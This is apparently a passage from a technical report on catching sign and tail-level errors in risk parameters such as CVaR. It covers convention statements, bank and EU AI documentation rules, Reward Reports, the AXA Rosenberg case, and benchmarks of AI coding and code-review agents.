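Agreement between independently written programs is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, because programmers tend to make the same mistakes even when they work separately. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 versions, written by various models in three programming languages, on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these shared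 failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, even though every agent had received 15 worked examples.

Redundancy still reduced failures, because a majority vote removes errors that only one version makes. Single versions failed 387 times on average. Groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible groups never failed.

Two programs often share a misread convention, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. If the specification reads "CVaR with α = 0.05" and gives no definition, two careful programmers may both take 0.05 for a confidence level, and their programs will agree. Zhang and Sjölund's formula copied an error from its source, Tang and colleagues' paper, so checking it against that paper would not catch the error. Two programs may also share an error because they call the same library. Even if their conventions differ, they may pass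 every comparison because the test data are symmetric or the level is 0.5.

The code above has this weakness too, because both functions receive the same `q`. If the caller supplies 0.95 where the requirement was the worst 5%, both return the same wrong answer. The second programmer should start from the requirement in words, such as "the average reward over the worst 5% of episodes", and choose the number independently. The comparison then checks how each programmer interpreted the parameter as well as the arithmetic.

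## Documentation and independent review

The expected answer in a test depends on what someone decided the risk parameter means. A convention statement records that decision in a form that programmers and reviewers can compare with the code, while a line such as "α = 0.05" leaves it out.

### What a convention statement contains

The statement needs six items: whether high outcomes are good, what the number measures, the sign of the function's output, the direction of optimisation, the parameter's neutral value, and one worked number. The example below is for a delivery robot trained with constrained reinforcement learning.

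| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| High outcomes | Return is a reward, so higher is better. Cost is the number of time steps per episode that the robot spends too close to an obstacle, so lower is better. |
| What the number measures | `tail_mass` is the share of episodes that CVaR averages, starting from the most costly. Its value is 0.05, meaning the worst 5% of episodes. |
| Sign of the output | CVaR is the average cost of those episodes, in time steps. It is never negative, and higher is worse. |
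| Direction | The optimiser maximises average return while keeping CVaR at or below 25. |
| Neutral value | At 1, CVaR equals the average cost. Lower values mean more caution. |
| Worked number | If one episode in twenty costs 100 and the other nineteen cost 10 each, CVaR is 100, which breaks the limit. |

A reviewer can check the worked number without understanding the formula. On the same twenty costs, misreading the tail level gives 14.7, averaging the lowest 5% gives 10, and flipping the sign of the output gives −100. All three are below the limit of 25, so any of these errors would let an unsafe robot pass.

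Tetteh and Fleming's wording is a good model. They call α the "upper-tail mass" of the cost and then explain that 0.1 "denotes the worst 10% of episodes". The first phrase is exact, but if someone later replaced costs with rewards, it would refer to the best outcomes, while the second would still be correct. They also state that cost measures undesirable behaviour, give the objective and the budget, and work through an example. The only item missing is the neutral value.

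Two other details in their paper are easy to misread. Their programs learn from discounted costs, in which later steps count for less, but the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, an episode that costs 1 at each of 1,000 steps has an undiscounted total of 1,000 and a discounted total of about 100, so whoever sets a budget needs to specify which total it limits. The training formula also contains a second α, with a subscript, which controls how random the robot's actions are. In a configuration file, `alpha: 0.1` could refer to either.

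For a parameter that can be positive or negative, such as the β of entropic risk, a worked number is needed to show which sign is cautious, because the neutral value of 0 doesn't. For instance, a statement could say that at β = −0.1 a normally distributed reward with mean 7 and variance 100 is worth 2, which is below the mean, so negative β is cautious.

### US guidance on model risk

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It was the main US text on checking banks' models for fifteen years. Developers were supposed to explain a model's mathematical specification in detail, and banks that called a model's outputs conservative were to support this with "a definition and measurement of that conservatism". A bank that followed both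 passages carefully would have written most of a convention statement.

The 2011 guidance also recommended sensitivity analysis, changing inputs and parameters slightly and checking that the output stays within an expected range. A level error can pass this check. For normally distributed losses, raising the tail mass from 0.05 to 0.06 should lower CVaR from 2.06 to 1.99 standard deviations above the mean. With a level error, CVaR rises from 0.11 to 0.13. The change is small, so the model looks stable, and only a validator who had predicted the direction would notice the error.

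The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. Validators are still meant to assess and document key modelling choices and assumptions, but the new text omits the 2011 passages on mathematical specification, sensitivity analysis, control of code changes and evidence of conservatism. Its documentation section is two sentences long and doesn't list what a document should contain.

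The new guidance is also not enforceable, and banks that ignore it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and "agentic" AI. It covers conventional portfolio optimisers, but it is less clear whether it covers a reinforcement learning system that trades on its own, because the guidance does not define "agentic". Regulators plan to request information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the same day.

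Neither version guarantees that a level or sign error would be found, but both include outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened. This would expose either error in a risk figure that the bank reports. Suppose daily losses are normally distributed around zero and the bank reports expected shortfall at 97.5%. Losses should exceed the reported figure on about 2 days in 250. After a level error they would exceed it on about 119 days, and after a sign error on about 248.

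An optimiser that only recommends trades might not report a risk figure that anyone can compare with losses. If an error makes the optimiser less cautious and raises its users' returns, they might not look for the fault. The 2011 guidance warned that users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must include, such as what the system is "designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. A provider could write that a robot "limits CVaR at α = 0.05" and reasonably believe this is enough. Providers must also keep signed test reports and describe the metrics they used. Those tests would reveal a level error if they measured the worst episodes independently, but could miss it if they measured only average cost.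 Performance tests would probably reveal a complete reversal of the objective, but might not reveal a wrong sign in the risk term alone.

In its guide to these documents, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, tells providers to describe each parameter's importance and its relationship to the optimisation objective. The guide's example, for a system that controls an insulin pump, gives the type of neural network and the inputs, which are blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar, and explains why the developers left out blood oxygen. It does not state what the system maximises or minimises, or how the system weighs too much insulin against too little. Since "parameters" here means inputs, a provider who copied the example might not mention a risk level.

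The same guide is much more careful about data. It requires providers to explain what the labels in a dataset mean, because a column called AGE could hold a patient's current age or their age when they contracted a disease. A similar rule for parameters called `alpha` would cover much of what a convention statement needs to include.

These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union published a regulation that postponed them, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The standards could still require stating the convention.

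### Model cards and Reward Reports

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended use, test results and limitations. Developers can also explain their objective there, as Argilla did in its card for Notus, which describes how it chose the preferred answers. But the format focuses on the finished model, so a card can be complete without giving a tail level or the reward's sign. Readers would notice an error only if the card happened to report results for the worst outcomes.

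Reward Reports are more relevant to convention errors. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes them as a complement to datasheets, which describe data, and model cards. A Reward Report describes the optimisation problem, including its assumptions, time horizon and specification components. A risk level would fit among those components. Teams write the report before deployment and update it afterwards, so a reviewer could also spot a convention that changed between versions.

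The "Optimization Intent" section of the template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a field for the goal, which covers the system's purpose, the planning horizon and the reasons for using a learned policy instead of a fixed or hand-designed one. A team could complete that field correctly without saying whether high outcomes are good or what a tail level of 0.05 means. The report would still give a reviewer a statement of the team's intent to compare with the code, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a level or sign error.

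### What an independent reviewer adds

The AXA Rosenberg case shows what can happen without independent review. Mismatched units removed most of an investment model's protection against one kind of risk. According to the SEC, nobody independently checked the code that linked the risk model to the optimiser. Only a "micro group" of trusted staff had full access to the model and all its code. None of them had compliance duties, and their leader was the senior official who later concealed the error.

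The firms told clients that their internal controls covered the company that developed the model, but the internal audit programme did not cover it. They also said an investment committee reviewed changes to the model, but the committee rarely met.

People outside the group had to infer the error from the model's behaviour. The London team needed months of testing to narrow it down, whereas the employee who found it could trace it to the code. We can't tell from one case how much of this difference was due to code access, but an outside reviewer needs to see the code as well as the results.

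The reviewer also needs the power to get a fault corrected. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get changes made. The AXA employee who found the error had the expertise but lacked the standing to get it corrected.

The settlement required the group to hire an independent consultant with experience in quantitative investing. The consultant's job included looking for weaknesses in how the firm wrote code, kept old versions of it and reported errors. The group and its two subsidiaries paid a $25 million penalty in addition to compensating clients.

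The reviewer should work out the correct value of a risk parameter before opening the configuration file. Someone who sees 0.95 in the file first may accept it without checking because it is a common value. The reviewer should then trace the number through every adapter and library call, because two components can each be correct and still use different conventions for it.

### Errors in AI-written code

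AI coding tools make mistakes of this general kind. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write input files for MOOSE, a physics simulation program, and compared the results with expert references in 220 cases. Depending on the model, 41–60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the one intended, as did 39–56% of those that ran to completion. These figures include all kinds of mismatch, so the rate for sign errors alone must be lower.

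*AInsteinBench* (2025), which tests coding agents on scientific software, describes errors closer to the ones in question. Sometimes the agent built the right mathematical structure but got a sign wrong, and sometimes it made a change that looked reasonable on its own but broke a convention the rest of the program relied on. An agent that adds a new risk function to an existing training program could easily make the same kinds of errors.

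Some apparent mistakes come from faulty specifications or tests, whose writers can make convention errors too. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) examined a benchmark of scientific programming problems and found 262 defects, 192 of which could make a correct solution fail. In 77 cases, the problem depended on an unstated convention. In one of these, the benchmark accepted only one of two valid sign choices for a Householder reflection, a standard step in matrix calculations. Another 33 defects were wrong reference answers, including sign errors.

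### Whether AI reviewers catch them

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The paper's benchmark contains 1,800 code changes, each with a bug that people later confirmed. An AI agent reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and could inspect and run the surrounding code. The best agent identified 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its top five comments, compared with 47.7% for the best result from a model five months older. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on one company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

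The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. Convention errors that have escaped human review are more like the second group. The agent's true detection rate for these errors could be even lower, because the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

Yang and colleagues describe several weaknesses in agents that matter for risk parameters. Agents did worse on bugs that required reasoning across parts of a program, and they sometimes misunderstood how an outside library behaved. An agent needs to reason across the program and understand both libraries to notice that 0.95 is right for PyPortfolioOpt and wrong for Riskfolio-Lib. Agents also sometimes believed misleading comments, so the note "worst 5%" beside `alpha=0.95` might reassure an agent instead of alerting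 it. They rarely ran the code, and even the best model did so in only 9.7% of its turns.

Other benchmarks measure different things. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI reviews of 350 code changes with human reviewers' comments. If the humans overlooked a reversed sign, an AI would get no credit for finding it. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) avoids this by using 174 changes with a known defect, and it scores detection separately from usefulness. A tool that makes ten sensible suggestions about style but misses the defect would score 100% for usefulness and zero for detection. The detection score is therefore the relevant one when choosing a tool to catch errors in risk parameters.

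Artificial bugs can make a tool look better than it is. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five language models on 150 samples and reported an F1 score of 0.847 on artificial bugs and 0.066 on real code changes. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are correct. Some of the difference may come from real faults that the benchmark did not label. Still, a reviewer that spots a planted minus sign in a short function may miss the same error in a real project.

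The overall scores do not show how often AI reviewers catch sign or level errors. *FEM-Bench* (2025) evaluates whether language models can write both correct scientific code and tests that reject wrong code. Researchers could use this design to measure something close to the missing rate by giving a model a convention statement and checking whether its tests reject versions of a CVaR function with the wrong level, tail or sign.

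Teams can improve their chances of catching errors by changing the AI reviewer's prompt. Yang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging agents to explore more improved bug detection by up to 5.8% at about 10% higher cost. For a risk parameter, the prompt could include the convention statement and tell the agent to run the function on the worked example.

### Written conventions or executable checks

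Some engineers argue that only automated checks change anything, because people can ignore a document and code can drift away from it. The AXA Rosenberg case strongly supports this view. A written policy required staff to tell senior managers about any breakdown in risk controls costing $25,000 or more, but staff who knew about the error broke that policy for months. Drift is a milder problem, as in Riskfolio-Lib, whose documentation describes a parameter that does not exist.

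However, executable checks can also fail. AXA Rosenberg ran simulations before releasing the faulty model and found nothing wrong. The work by Song and colleagues shows how much a check depends on its specification. Their checker compares the equations in a simulation file with the intended ones and reports the differences to a language model, which then repairs the file. When the intended equations came from the language model's own reading of the request, this could work worse than asking the model to check itself. The checker became the better option as the researchers corrected errors in that reading.

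The evidence therefore favours enforcing a convention with executable checks, but somebody has to write the convention down correctly first. The evidence does not show how much a written statement changes what programmers do. A direct experiment would give two groups the same task, one with only "α = 0.05" and the other with a full convention statement, and count how many programmers in each group averaged the wrong outcomes. No such experiment appears to have been published.

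Teams can keep the code consistent with its documentation by storing the worked example in a file that both the documentation and the automatic tests read. If a programmer changes the function so that the example's twenty costs no longer give 100, the test fails and the team has to correct either the code or the documentation. The person who set the safety requirement should approve the example, since a test based on the wrong tail would enforce the mistake.
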